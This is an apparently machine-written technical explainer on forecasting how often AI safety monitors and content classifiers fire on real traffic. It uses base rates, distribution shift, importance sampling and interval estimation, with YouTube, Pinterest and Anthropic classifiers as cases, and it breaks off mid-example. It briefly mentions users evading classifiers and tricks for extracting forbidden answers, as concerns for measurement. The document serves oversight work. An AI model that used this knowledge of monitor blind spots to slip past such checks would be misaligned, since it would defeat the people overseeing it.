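# Estimating how often AI monitors and classifiers fire on real traffic

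## What a firing rate is and why a test result may not predict it

A monitor, also called a filter or a classifier, is a learned system that reads the items passing through a service and acts on some of them. The items can be posts on a social network, questions to a chatbot, the chatbot's answers or the records of hospital patients. Anthropic, for example, guards its Claude models with classifiers that it trains on synthetic examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a version in which one classifier screens what the user types and another screens what the model writes back.

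The monitor gives each item a score that rises with the apparent chance that the item belongs to the class the monitor is meant to detect, such as requests for help with a weapon. A score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance, because scores match actual frequencies only if the monitor is calibrated. The operator sets a threshold, and the monitor fires on every item that scores at or above it. Firing may mean blocking the item, queuing it for a human reviewer or rerouting it to another model. The firing rate is the share of items on which the monitor fires, and the acceptance rate is one minus the firing rate. An operator wants to know the firing rate before switching the monitor on because it determines how many users get blocked and how many alerts somebody has to read.

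A firing rate depends on which action counts as firing. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, counts a message as flagged when the service recommends review or blocking, but not when it only records the message. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic system in which a first stage that uses little compute passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more, and the system as a whole refused 0.05%. Both numbers are firing rates, though the first is about a hundred times the second. The rate of passing traffic to the second classifier drives computing costs, while the refusal rate drives complaints.

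### The arithmetic of a rare class

Three more quantities connect a test result to a firing rate. The base rate π (also called prevalence) is the share of items that truly belong to the class, "harmful" for short. The true positive rate t is the share of harmful items on which the monitor fires, and the false positive rate f is the share of harmless items on which it fires. Every alert comes from one group or the other, so the firing rate r is

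r = πt + (1 − π)f

This equation is the law of total probability. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) use it in reverse, solving for π from the share of items a classifier flags.

If a monitor flags 95% of harmful items (t) and 1% of harmless ones (f), it fires on 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 1% = 48% of a test set that is half harmful. The firing rate on live traffic should be much lower, because harmful items are likely to be much rarer there. If one item in a thousand is harmful and t and f stay the same, 100,000 items include 100 harmful ones, of which the monitor flags 95, and 99,900 harmless ones, of which it flags 999. That makes 1,094 alerts, a firing rate of 1.09%, and only about 9% of the alerts are correct.

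Now suppose f is 3% on the service's real harmless traffic, instead of the 1% measured in the test. There are still 95 correct alerts, but false alerts rise to 2,997. The firing rate becomes 3.1%, and a review team staffed for 1,100 alerts receives nearly 3,100.

For a rare class, then, the firing rate is very nearly f. Doubling the base rate from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 94 alerts per 100,000 items, while raising f from 1% to 2% adds 999. The true positive rate, t, has little effect, and a monitor that missed every harmful item would still fire on 1.0% of this traffic. An evaluation that mainly measures t is therefore informative about safety but provides almost no information about how often the monitor fires.

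Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is πt divided by r. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of phishing websites, gives this formula and notes that precision falls as the base rate falls, even if t and f stay the same. Ignoring that dependence is the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites work by Bar-Hillel from 1980. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools for predicting violent crime, calculates that at a base rate of 1%, a tool must be at least 99 times as likely to flag a true case as a false one for at least half its alerts to be correct. By the same rule, the ratio must be at least 999 at a base rate of 0.1%, compared with 95 for the monitor in the example.

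The same monitor can fire at very different rates on tests and on real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9–100% of transcripts as tests in every category of conventional evaluation, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. In the equation, the evaluations have π = 1, so their rate measures t, while production has π close to 0, so its rate is close to f. The evaluation rate therefore could not have been used to work out the production rate. The researchers report anecdotally that the false alarms in production came largely from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

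The rate f depends on the harmless items it is averaged over as well as on the monitor, and test sets contain unusual items. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) warns that testers often write harmless cases to be difficult, so the monitor may do better on ordinary traffic than on the test. In the worked example, the monitor did worse on traffic than on the test, and we can't know the direction of the error without looking at the traffic. When a program writes the test items, their style also affects the result. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) describes a rate on constructed items as depending on both the classifier and the item generator, and does not present its own rates as estimates for a deployed detector.

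A firing rate measured on real conversations from one source may not hold on traffic from another. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two classifier systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On Anthropic's production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Both rates were lower than the public data suggested, but by different factors, so an evaluator could not have measured the gap on one system and used it to correct the estimate for the other.

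### Three ways for traffic to differ

The items at hand are the source sample, and the real items are the target traffic. Distribution shift is any difference between the two in which items occur or in what those items mean. Researchers classify shifts by what stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the mix of items changes but the chance that a given item is harmful stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of posts on two platforms: a given post expresses the same sentiment on either, but the platforms attract different posts. On a chat service, the mix might shift towards chemistry because a university buys access for its students. The students' questions are harmless, but the monitor could fire on them more often. Anthropic's first classifiers added 0.38 percentage points of refusals on production traffic, but on chemistry conversations that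 the company picked out from WildChat, they blocked a further 3.4% of queries that the model itself had answered. Some of that ninefold gap may come from the change of data source. After such a shift, t and f from the old traffic no longer hold, because each class has a different make-up.

Under label shift (González and colleagues call it prior probability shift), the base rate changes, but the make-up of the harmful items and of the harmless items stays the same. This could happen if a forum spread a trick for extracting forbidden answers, and three times as many people then sent the same sort of harmful request. Because t and f carry over, the evaluator can put the new π into the equation. With the monitor from the worked example, a rise in π from 0.1% to 0.3% moves the firing rate only from 1.09% to 1.28%, so a tripling of abuse would be hard to see in the alert count.

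Concept shift means that the same item now has a different chance of counting as harmful. For example, a chat service might decide that detailed advice on picking locks, which it used to allow, now breaks its rules, while users go on sending the same messages. González and colleagues regard this as the hardest shift for estimating a base rate, because the definition of what is being counted has changed. It is the easiest shift for estimating a firing rate, because an unchanged monitor fires exactly as often on the same items as it did before. The change only affects which of its alerts count as correct.

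*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) argues that an evaluator can't tell from the data which kind of shift has happened without labels from the target traffic. It shows that finding the new base rate is an ill-posed problem unless the evaluator adds an assumption. For example, suppose an evaluator can observe only whether a message concerns chemistry. Last month 10% of messages did, 1% of those were harmful, and no other messages were, so the base rate was 0.1%. This month 20% of messages concern chemistry.

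If this is covariate shift, 1% of the chemistry messages are still harmful and the base rate is now 0.2%. If it is label shift, 9.9% of harmless messages still concern chemistry, so harmful messages must account for the rise, which requires a base rate of 11.2%. The second explanation seems less plausible, but it fits the observed traffic equally well, and the two base rates differ by a factor of 56. Under either explanation, the firing rate of a monitor that fires on every chemistry message has risen from 10% to 20%.

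### What needs labels and what does not

Once the operator has fixed the monitor and its threshold, each item either triggers the monitor or does not, so the firing rate depends only on which items arrive. The operator can measure this rate by running the monitor on a random sample of the traffic and counting how many items trigger it, without deciding whether any item was harmful.

Researchers who estimate base rates call this procedure "classify and count" and use it mostly as a naive baseline that better methods should beat. Tasche explains that, as the sample grows, the count converges on the share of items that the classifier assigns to the class, which need not equal the share that belongs to it. The count is therefore a bad estimate of π, but it is exactly the right estimate of r, because the firing rate is the share that the classifier assigns to the class.

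It follows that an evaluator can build up a forecast from kinds of item without knowing which items are harmful, given the firing rate on each kind and the share of traffic that each kind makes up. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well language models simulate environments in text, happens to supply an extreme case. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused 374 of the benchmark's 526 items about code (71%) and 11 of its 334 items about games (3%). If a service consisted half of such code items and half of such games items, it would see refusals on 37% of them. With one code item for every nine games items it would see 10%. Nothing about the model or its safeguards differs between these two services. (They are imaginary, and benchmark items are not ordinary requests, so neither figure says how often Fable 5.1 refuses in practice.)

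Many monitors read the model's answer as well as the user's question, so each item is the whole exchange. If a new model answers the same questions differently, the firing rate can therefore change.

Labels are needed to split alerts into correct and false ones. Suppose the operator of the example monitor sees it fire on 3.1% of traffic and still believes the test result of f = 1%. Solving the equation for the base rate gives π = (r − f)/(t − f), or about 2.2%, which is 22 times the true value of 0.1%. Only human review of a sample of alerts would correct the mistake. Labels are also needed when a forecast is made without traffic data, using t, f and an assumed base rate, since t and f come from labelled items and the assumption about π needs some basis. In that situation *SITO* reports precision at several assumed prevalences (1%, 5% and 10%), which at least shows how much precision depends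 on the assumption.

### What the evaluator has to work with

How to predict a firing rate depends mostly on what traffic the evaluator can get at.

| What the evaluator has | What to do | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of target traffic on which the monitor can run | Count the share that fires | The sample is large enough, and traffic stays as it is |
| A biased sample with known sampling probabilities | Reweight, so that under-sampled items count for more | Every kind of item had some chance of selection |
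| A biased sample with unknown sampling probabilities | Estimate the weights by comparing the sample with what is known of the traffic | The comparison captures the differences that matter to the monitor |
| No target traffic yet | Forecast under a stated assumption | The assumption |

The first row is much better than the others, and some teams in the other rows could be in it. *Online Adaptive Metrics for Model Evaluation on Non-representative Offline Test Data* (Piovano, Le and colleagues) describes how Amazon's labelled test sets drift away from live traffic, because engineers deliberately over-sample interesting cases and because annotation takes so long that seasons and usage change. But the paper assumes that a team can sample unlabelled live items at random whenever it likes. Such a team lacks labels, but it doesn't need them to estimate a firing rate.

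Privacy is one obstacle to getting a representative sample. The OpenAI researchers worked with about 1.3 million conversations, all from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, Enterprise customers and API traffic, and they caution that their production estimates best represent the remaining traffic. Even a random sample of that remaining traffic is a biased sample of the whole. Outside researchers have less access still, because only the company that runs a private service has representative traffic from it.

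Another reason for not measuring the firing rate on real traffic is the cost of running the monitor. Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, cites OpenAI's remark that monitoring all tool use by its Astra model takes significant computing power. Cost seems the weakest of the usual reasons, at least for short texts, because monitoring a sample costs far less than monitoring the full stream. At a firing rate of 0.05%, 100,000 random items would yield around 50 alerts, give or take 7, which is plenty for planning. Anthropic went further and obtained the 0.05% figure by running its newer system for a month in shadow deployment, in which the monitor scores real traffic but its verdicts don't affect users.

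If a monitor reads answers from a model that has no users yet, the target traffic does not exist, so even an evaluator with money and permissions cannot sample it. The evaluator can feed old conversations to the new model and run the monitor on its answers, but this assumes that people will bring the new model roughly the same requests. Williams and colleagues name several things that could break this assumption, including new applications, world events and seasonal changes in use.

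### Messages, sessions and users

A firing rate also needs a denominator. Suppose a monitor flags 0.5% of messages, and an operator wants to know how many sessions it will interrupt. If flags are independent, the share of n-message sessions with at least one flag is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 9.5% for sessions of 20 messages. A user who sends 100 messages in a month has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once, so a monitor with a low per-message rate could still annoy a large share of customers.

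The assumption of independence is doubtful for conversations, though. People stick to a topic, and a monitor that evaluates each answer in the context of the whole conversation, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do, may keep firing because of something said ten messages earlier. If every flag falls in a session where all 20 messages are flagged, the monitor flags only 0.5% of sessions, but if no session gets more than one flag, it flags 10%. The rate per message is the same in both cases, so it determines the rate per session only to within a factor of 20.

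Figures from a real service fall in between. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, it estimates 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These are estimates of how common such conversations are, not firing rates, but the same arithmetic applies. If messages were independent, then at rates this low, the share of users divided by the share of messages would roughly equal the number of messages an average user sends in a week. That gives seven messages for psychosis or mania and five for emotional attachment. The same population can't have both averages, so unless rounding explains the difference, the signs must cluster in some people's conversations, and to different degrees for different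 conditions.

Published rates also do not always use the same unit. Anthropic's 0.38% came from a sample of conversations, while its 0.05% is a proportion of queries, so the drop reflects a smaller unit as well as a better system.

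## How YouTube and Pinterest correct a sample chosen to be risky

To estimate what share of its videos break a given rule, YouTube has people review a sample of them. Liu explained in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) that holding the relative error to 20% takes roughly 100 violating videos. If one video in a thousand violates the rule, reviewers would have to watch about 100,000 randomly chosen videos to find that many. For rules that are broken more rarely, YouTube's random samples often contained no violations. YouTube therefore deliberately biases the sample toward videos that a classifier scores as high-risk. The share of violations in this sample is much too high, but YouTube can correct for this because it knows how much more likely it made each video to be selected.

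Pinterest, a site where users share images and videos, does much the same every day. Both companies estimate the prevalence of violations, but their formulas need only a yes or a no for each sampled item. If "the monitor fires" replaces "the item violates", the same formulas give a monitor's firing rate. This is useful when a new monitor costs too much to run on a large random sample, or when a team wants to reuse a risky sample that it drew for another purpose. A firing rate needs no labels, so there are no reviewer mistakes to correct for.

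### Why weighting removes the bias

Let p(x) be the share of target traffic that item x makes up, and q(x) the chance that a single draw for the sample picks x. Let a(x) be 1 if the monitor fires on x and 0 if it doesn't. The firing rate r is then a sum over all items in the traffic:

r = Σ a(x) p(x) = Σ q(x) · a(x) · p(x)/q(x)

The second form only multiplies and divides by q(x), but it turns r into an average over items drawn with probabilities q. The ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight, which is how many times more common the item is in the traffic than in the sample. A team that draws n items can therefore estimate r by adding up the weights of the items that fired and dividing by n:

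r̂ = (1/n) Σ a(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

This is importance sampling. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, shows that the estimate is unbiased as long as q(x) is above zero for every item in the traffic on which the monitor fires. (This is the overlap condition.) Nothing else about q matters for bias. A badly chosen q costs precision, though, as the variance shows:

Var(r̂) = (1/n) [Σ a(x) p(x)²/q(x) − r²]

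Because q(x) is in the denominator, the sum becomes large when the monitor fires on items that are common in the traffic but rarely sampled.

Sometimes a team knows the weights only up to a constant. It may know that one item was ten times as likely to enter the sample as another, for example, without knowing either probability. The ratio form, also called self-normalised, divides by the total weight so that the constant cancels:

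r̃ = Σ a(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ)

The ratio form has a small bias that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. It requires q(x) to be above zero for every item in the traffic, including items on which the monitor does not fire, because the denominator must cover all the traffic. Its variance is approximately the average of w²(a − r)² over draws from q, divided by n.

Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure of the loss is Kish's effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If the weights are fixed and every result has the same variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)², the same as the average of an unweighted sample of (Σw)²/Σw² items. The effective sample size equals the actual sample size when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one item has nearly all the weight.

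### A costly monitor on 1,000 items

Suppose a team wants to know how often a new monitor would fire on 1,000,000 items, but can run it on only 1,000 of them. An old classifier that takes little compute has already scored every item, and the team uses the scores to sort the items into three bands by risk. It uses half of the 1,000 runs on the riskiest band.

| Band of the old score | Items | Sampled | Fired | Weight | Contribution to the estimate |
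|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.40 points |
| Middle | 90,000 | 300 | 15 | 0.3 | 0.45 points |
| Low | 900,000 | 200 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.45 points |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 216 | | 1.30 points |

The raw firing rate is 216 in 1,000, or 21.6%. The high band is 1% of the traffic but 50% of the sample, so each of its items has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The low band is 90% of the traffic and 20% of the sample, which gives a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The weighted estimate is (200 × 0.02 + 15 × 0.3 + 1 × 4.5)/1,000 = 1.3%, about a seventeenth of the raw rate.

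To find the standard error, the team estimates the sum in the variance formula by averaging aw² over the sample. That gives (200 × 0.02² + 15 × 0.3² + 1 × 4.5²)/1,000 = 0.0217. Subtracting 0.013², dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.46 percentage points. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 2.2%, or roughly 4,000 to 22,000 alerts per million items, which is too wide a range for planning the size of a review team.

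Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the one low-band item that fired, which accounts for a third of the estimate and 93% of the sum of squares. The estimate would have been 0.85% if that item had not fired, and 1.75% if a second low-band item had fired.

The team would have done better with a simple random sample. At a true rate of 1.3%, 1,000 random items would yield only about 13 alerts, but the standard error would be 0.36 points. Because the team sampled to find alerts, it now knows the firing rate in the high band to within a couple of points, but knows too little about the band that holds 90% of the traffic.

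Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 245, which overstates the loss of precision. A random sample of 245 items would have a standard error of 0.72 points, but the actual standard error is 0.46 points, which matches a random sample of about 600. Elvira (2018) describes effective sample size as a comparison of variances, and comparing them directly gives the 600. Kish's formula uses only the weights, and its derivation assumes that they are unrelated to the results. In this example they are related, because the heavily weighted items come from a band where the monitor almost never fires and the results hardly vary. Owen also questions this assumption in his slides.

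One of Owen's examples shows how effective sample size can help and how it can mislead. He estimates the chance that a software project of ten tasks with random lengths takes more than 70 days. He first sampled from a version where every task took four times as long. The effective sample size was 4.9 from 10,000 draws, and one draw held 43% of the weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path and took 200,000 draws. The effective sample size was only 7,470, but the variance was about 1,200 times lower than plain sampling would have given. A very low effective sample size is a good reason to look for a dominant item, but effective sample size doesn't measure the precision of a particular estimate.

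### How much to oversample

If YouTube knew which videos violated the rule, the best design would sample only those, in proportion to their share of traffic. Since it doesn't know, Liu works with g, the chance that a video with a given score is a violation. With a(x) replaced by its expected value g(x), the variance depends on Σ g(x)p(x)²/q(x). Minimising this while the probabilities q(x) sum to 1 makes g(x)p(x)²/q(x)² the same for every item, so

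q(x) ∝ p(x) √g(x)

Because the rule takes a square root, a video that is 100 times as likely as another to be a violation should be only 10 times as likely to enter the sample. In the worked example, g is the chance that the new monitor fires, which is 40% in the high band and 0.5% in the low band, a ratio of 80. A high-band item should therefore have been about 9 times as likely to enter the sample as a low-band item, but the team made it 225 times as likely.

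If the team had followed the rule, it would have sampled about 70, 223 and 706 items from the high, middle and low bands. It would have expected only 43 alerts instead of 216, but the standard error would have been 0.28 points, which a random sample would need around 1,600 items to match. The number of alerts in a sample is therefore a poor guide to how well the sample measures the firing rate.

The team has to guess g before it runs the monitor, but a wrong guess only makes the estimate less precise. Liu warns that a classifier's score is usually not a calibrated probability on real traffic, because engineers train classifiers on data with extra violations. YouTube can instead estimate g from past samples, either by fitting a smooth curve to the scores or by grouping them into buckets. It has to weight those samples too, because it drew them in a biased way. It may also need to favour recent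 samples, because people who upload forbidden videos learn to get low scores.

### Fixing the number of items in each band

When the evaluator draws items at random with probabilities q, the number from each band varies by chance, which adds noise. Post-stratification removes this noise. The evaluator divides the number of firings in each band by the number of items drawn from it, then averages these rates, weighting each by the band's known share of traffic. In the worked example, the team fixed the number of items from each band beforehand, so both calculations give 1.3%.

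With post-stratification, the best sampling rate is proportional to √(g(1 − g)) instead of √g. This rate peaks at g = 0.5 and falls above it, because a band in which the monitor nearly always fires needs few checks. Liu found little difference between the two rules for violations, since few videos are highly likely to be violations. The choice of rule could matter more for a new monitor that closely resembles the old classifier, because the monitor would fire on almost everything the classifier scores highly.

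Post-stratification also helps when results are missing. YouTube may review the riskiest videos first, so on the day of the calculation the unreviewed ones are mostly low-scoring. Suppose the new monitor in the example had timed out on a random half of the low-band sample. If the team divided by the 900 completed runs without adjusting the weights, its estimate would average 1.19% instead of 1.3%. Post-stratification would still average 1.3%, because within each band the completed runs represent the missing ones. If the monitor timed out mainly on items that would have made it fire, reweighting by band could not correct the estimate. In that situation, Liu advises waiting until few results are missing.

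A design can also divide traffic into bands (strata) and sample unequally within each one. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) studies this design for estimating how often a classifier makes mistakes. Each band gets a share of the sample equal to its share of the traffic. Within a band, the method favours items with risky scores and weights the results to correct for this. It then averages the bands' estimates, weighted by band size. The estimate is unbiased if every item in a band has some chance of selection, the weighted results have finite variance, and draws within a band are independent.

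According to the paper, the method beats stratified random sampling, which samples evenly inside each band, when its weighting lowers the variance within bands on average. It need not do so in every band. The paper's condition for beating ordinary importance sampling is less trustworthy, because the proof treats the average weighted result in a band as equal to the band's own error rate. That is true only if ordinary importance sampling would give every band its normal share of the sample, in which case stratifying can only help.

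The worked example is a counterexample to the published inequality, which implies that the paper's stratified method should have a smaller standard error than importance sampling. With the three bands as strata and every item within a band equally likely to be drawn, the stratified method draws 10, 90 and 900 items and has a standard error of 0.33 points. Importance sampling by the square-root rule has a standard error of 0.28 points. The stratified method does worse because it samples each band in proportion to its traffic, so it doesn't oversample any band. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro choose this allocation because the best one depends on variances that an evaluator can't know without labels, but an operator with past samples, like YouTube, can estimate them.

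The experiments cover six datasets on which classifiers made mistakes on between 0.44% and 18.9% of items. On the dataset with the lowest error rate, a proprietary industrial one, 500 labels were equivalent to about 3,160 random ones when chosen by the combined method, about 2,090 with ordinary importance sampling, and about 1,285 with stratified random sampling. On a small breast cancer dataset, importance sampling with a poorly aimed score was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling, while the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient. But on handwritten digits with 80 labels, importance sampling was 3.44 times as efficient as random sampling and the combined method only 2.20 times. Importance sampling was also slightly ahead on the proprietary data at 2,500 labels. Adaptive importance sampling, which updates the design as labels come in, did better still on MNIST, another set of handwritten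 digits. Fixed strata seem most useful for guarding against a bad score when the sample is small.

### Capping the weights

Buckets can break the overlap condition. If past samples contain no violations in the lowest-scoring bucket, its estimated g is zero and the square-root rule never samples it again. Violations could then pile up there without affecting the estimate. Liu's remedy is a defensive mixture, which draws a fraction λ of the sample from ordinary traffic and the rest from the risky design:

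q_λ(x) = λp(x) + (1 − λ)q(x)

Since q_λ(x) is at least λp(x), no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 and 1,000 items, the largest possible weight is 10, so a single item can move the estimate by at most one percentage point. Owen's bound on the variance implies that, for a rare event, the whole sample is at worst about as precise as its random tenth alone. Liu suggests a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. A defensive mixture can be less precise than a risk-based design that happens to be very good, because it draws part of its sample from ordinary traffic.

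### Intervals that are too narrow

The standard 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) can be unreliable in these designs. Brown, Cai and DasGupta showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that its coverage (how often it contains the true value) is erratic even for a simple proportion. They also found that textbook rules for when the interval is safe to use cannot be trusted.

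In the worked example, if the monitor fires on 0.5% of low-band items, there is a 37% chance that it fires on none of the 200 sampled. The estimate is then about 0.85%, and the calculated standard error drops from 0.46 percentage points to 0.12 because the sample lacks the heavily weighted item that caused most of the variance. The team would report an interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.1%, which looks precise but excludes the true rate of 1.3%.

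Liu found the same thing in simulations. When 1,000 samples included no violations from the low-risk bucket, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small. With 10,000 samples, about seven should be violations from that bucket, but around a third of repetitions had five or fewer, and their standard error was at least 9% too small. Oversampling risky items makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer draws for the low-risk bucket, where each violation has the most weight.

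The Wilson interval avoids the collapse. It computes the standard error that each candidate rate would imply and keeps the rates that are compatible with the data. Its centre is the rate the evaluator would get after adding about two positives and two negatives to the sample. Making these additions separately in each band adds far too much when events are rare. In the example, it would raise the centre of the low band's interval from 0.5% to 1.4%, and that band alone would then contribute almost the entire original estimate. Yan and Su's *Stratified Wilson and Newcombe Confidence Intervals for Multiple Binomial Proportions* proposes a version for several groups, in which the additions to each group depend on the width of the overall interval.

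Liu ran a simulation designed to resemble YouTube's data, with five strata and 4,000 repetitions. The standard interval contained the true value too rarely until the sample reached about 100,000. The stratified Wilson interval was slightly wider than necessary, which is the safer error when planning capacity. Liu also recommends using few strata, citing textbooks that report little gain beyond five to ten. Each stratum should contain both positives and negatives.

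YouTube combined importance sampling with post-stratification, which more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and narrowed the interval by over 30%. Doubling a random sample would narrow the interval by about as much, so the method saves reviewers substantial time, though less than the tripled count suggests.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest measures how much violating content people see, so an image that a million people view counts for more than one that nobody opens. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for over a year. Each item gets a sampling weight

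ω = C^ν (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views that day and s is a risk score from an existing safety model. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly the sample favours popular and risky items, and the small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero. An item's chance q of being drawn is its ω divided by the total. (So ω is high for items that Pinterest wants to sample, whereas an importance weight is low for them.) Items without a score get a stand-in such as the day's median.

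Writing Y = 1 for a violation and Y = 0 otherwise, the prevalence estimate is the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator:

Σ (C·Y/q) / Σ (C/q)

This is the ratio form from above, with views as the measure of traffic. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1 in production. Views then cancel out of C/q, so each item's weight is inversely proportional to its score. An item scored 0.02 counts 40 times as much as one scored 0.8. For a monitor on chat messages, where each message counts once, C would always be 1.

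To draw the sample from a stream of tens of millions of items, the system gives each one a random number U between 0 and 1, computes −log(U)/ω, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with a larger ω tend to get smaller results, so they are more likely to be kept. This method can pick each item only once, but the formula assumes that items can repeat. Liu warns that this mismatch can bias an estimate when a few items are extremely popular. Dobi and colleagues report that the two ways of sampling gave similar estimates in practice, and they store the cutoff for keeping an item so that they can approximate the true selection chances.

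A language model then labels the sampled items according to the written policy, and people check a random part of its work. When violations are rare, the model's mistakes need a separate correction. The system publishes an estimate with a 95% interval and uses the same sample to break it down by country, content age or part of the site. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest expects to detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% of the average level. The formula behind such figures assumes that errors on different days are independent, so the researchers treat its results as a best case and check them against past data.

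The published evidence on precision comes mostly from a simulation with 300,000 artificial items, about 0.5% of them violations. The researchers drew 500 samples of 10,000 items for each setting. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the spread of the estimates by 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the spread by about another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the spread was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

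Liu's square-root rule explains why the best exponent is near 2 in this simulation. Given how the simulation generates its scores, the odds of a violation grow with the 4.5th power of s/(1 − s), so √g grows roughly as s^2.25 at low scores. If the score were a calibrated probability, the best exponent would be 0.5, and even Pinterest's production setting of 1 would sample risky items too heavily. The right exponent depends on how the score relates to the probability of a violation, so another team can't simply copy Pinterest's.

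In production, favouring content with high risk scores multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 for three policies. Pinterest does not publish how much narrower its intervals became. In the simulation at γ = 4, the sample contained many more violations but the estimate was worse, so these factors alone don't establish a gain in precision.

### When the risk score goes stale

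Dobi and colleagues claim that if the risk score gets worse over time, the interval widens but the estimate does not become biased. They first made this claim without an experiment on drift. The revised version of their paper adds one, in which they make the scores of violating and harmless items less distinct without changing the items.

| Drift in the score | Bias relative to the true rate | Spread of estimates | Violations in the sample | Effective sample size as a share of the sample |
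|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2% | 1.00 | 1.9% | 0.43 |
| Moderate | 0.0% | 1.27 | 1.2% | 0.43 |
| Severe | +0.2% | 1.63 | 0.8% | 0.49 |

The claim about bias is correct, apart from the small bias of the ratio form, because the score only sets q and the weights cancel q however bad the score is. The effective sample size even rose slightly as the estimates got worse, since Kish's formula doesn't depend on how many violations the sample contains. Pinterest therefore tracks the number of violations as well.

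The claim about the interval has less support. The experiment measured how much estimates varied across 500 repeated samples, and nobody can observe that variation in production. It did not test whether the interval calculated from one day's sample widens by the same amount or still contains the true value, and Liu's simulations give reason for doubt. Pinterest also calculates intervals by resampling the day's data, but resampling cannot add a kind of violation that the day's sample missed.

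Suppose, in the worked example, that the monitor at first never fires in the low band, so the true firing rate is 0.85%. Then some users find a way of writing that gets past the old classifier but not the new monitor, which now fires on 0.3% of low-band items. The true rate rises to 1.12%. A daily sample of 200 low-band items would contain none of the new cases on 55% of days. On those days the team would typically see an estimate of 0.85%, with an interval ending just below 1.1%, and conclude that nothing had changed. On the other days the estimate would jump by at least 0.45 percentage points. The average over many days would be right, but on most days the team would get a low estimate with a narrow interval. Pinterest's much larger samples make this less likely, except for rare violations with the lowest scores.

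The experiment did not cover that kind of evasion, because the score remained useful even under severe drift, averaging 0.5 for violating items and about 0.29 for harmless ones. The constant ε also offers little protection. It was one millionth in the simulation, which allows weights of up to about 200,000, whereas a defensive mixture with λ = 0.1 would cap them at 10. A team that expects people to evade its old classifier should therefore reserve part of the sample for random traffic.

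The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the team also computes the weights from the probabilities it used when it drew the sample. If the team in the example updated its classifier and then weighted the sample by the new bands, an item that moved from high to low would count 225 times as much as it should. Pinterest stores the weights with every daily sample, and when it updates the risk model, it computes the estimate with both the old and the new scores to check that the results agree. A team without such records has to estimate the weights, and any error in them can bias the estimated firing rate.

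## Unknown sampling probabilities in Amazon's voice data and Gemini's long inputs

Many test sets have no sampling records. Engineers add prompts that once caused problems, experts write others, and nobody knows how likely any item was to be included. The importance weight p(x)/q(x) still exists, but p(x) and q(x) are both unknown. A team can estimate the ratio if it has a random sample of live items to compare with the test set.

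If the monitor can run on those live items, the team should just count how often it fires. Weights are useful when the team knows something about the live items but can't run the monitor on them. For example, a service might delete messages after 30 days and keep only each one's length, language and topic.

### Turning a classifier into weights

One approach would be to estimate p and q separately and divide. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), which concerns medical prediction, calls that kind of estimation notoriously difficult and describes an easier route. The team pools the two samples and trains a classifier to tell live items from test items. Let d(x) be the probability it gives that item x came from the live sample. If the pool contains n_S test items (the source) and n_T live items (the target), item x should turn up about n_S q(x) times among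 the former and n_T p(x) times among the latter. Bayes' rule then gives

d(x) = n_T p(x) / (n_T p(x) + n_S q(x))

Dividing d(x) by 1 − d(x) cancels the denominator and leaves (n_T/n_S) × p(x)/q(x). Rearranging gives the weight:

w(x) = (n_S/n_T) × d(x)/(1 − d(x))

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives the same formula. The formula includes the factor n_S/n_T because doubling the live sample would double the odds d/(1 − d) without any change in the traffic.

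Suppose a team has 1,000 test messages, mostly about chemistry, and 10,000 live messages, few of them about chemistry. The classifier's only input is the topic.

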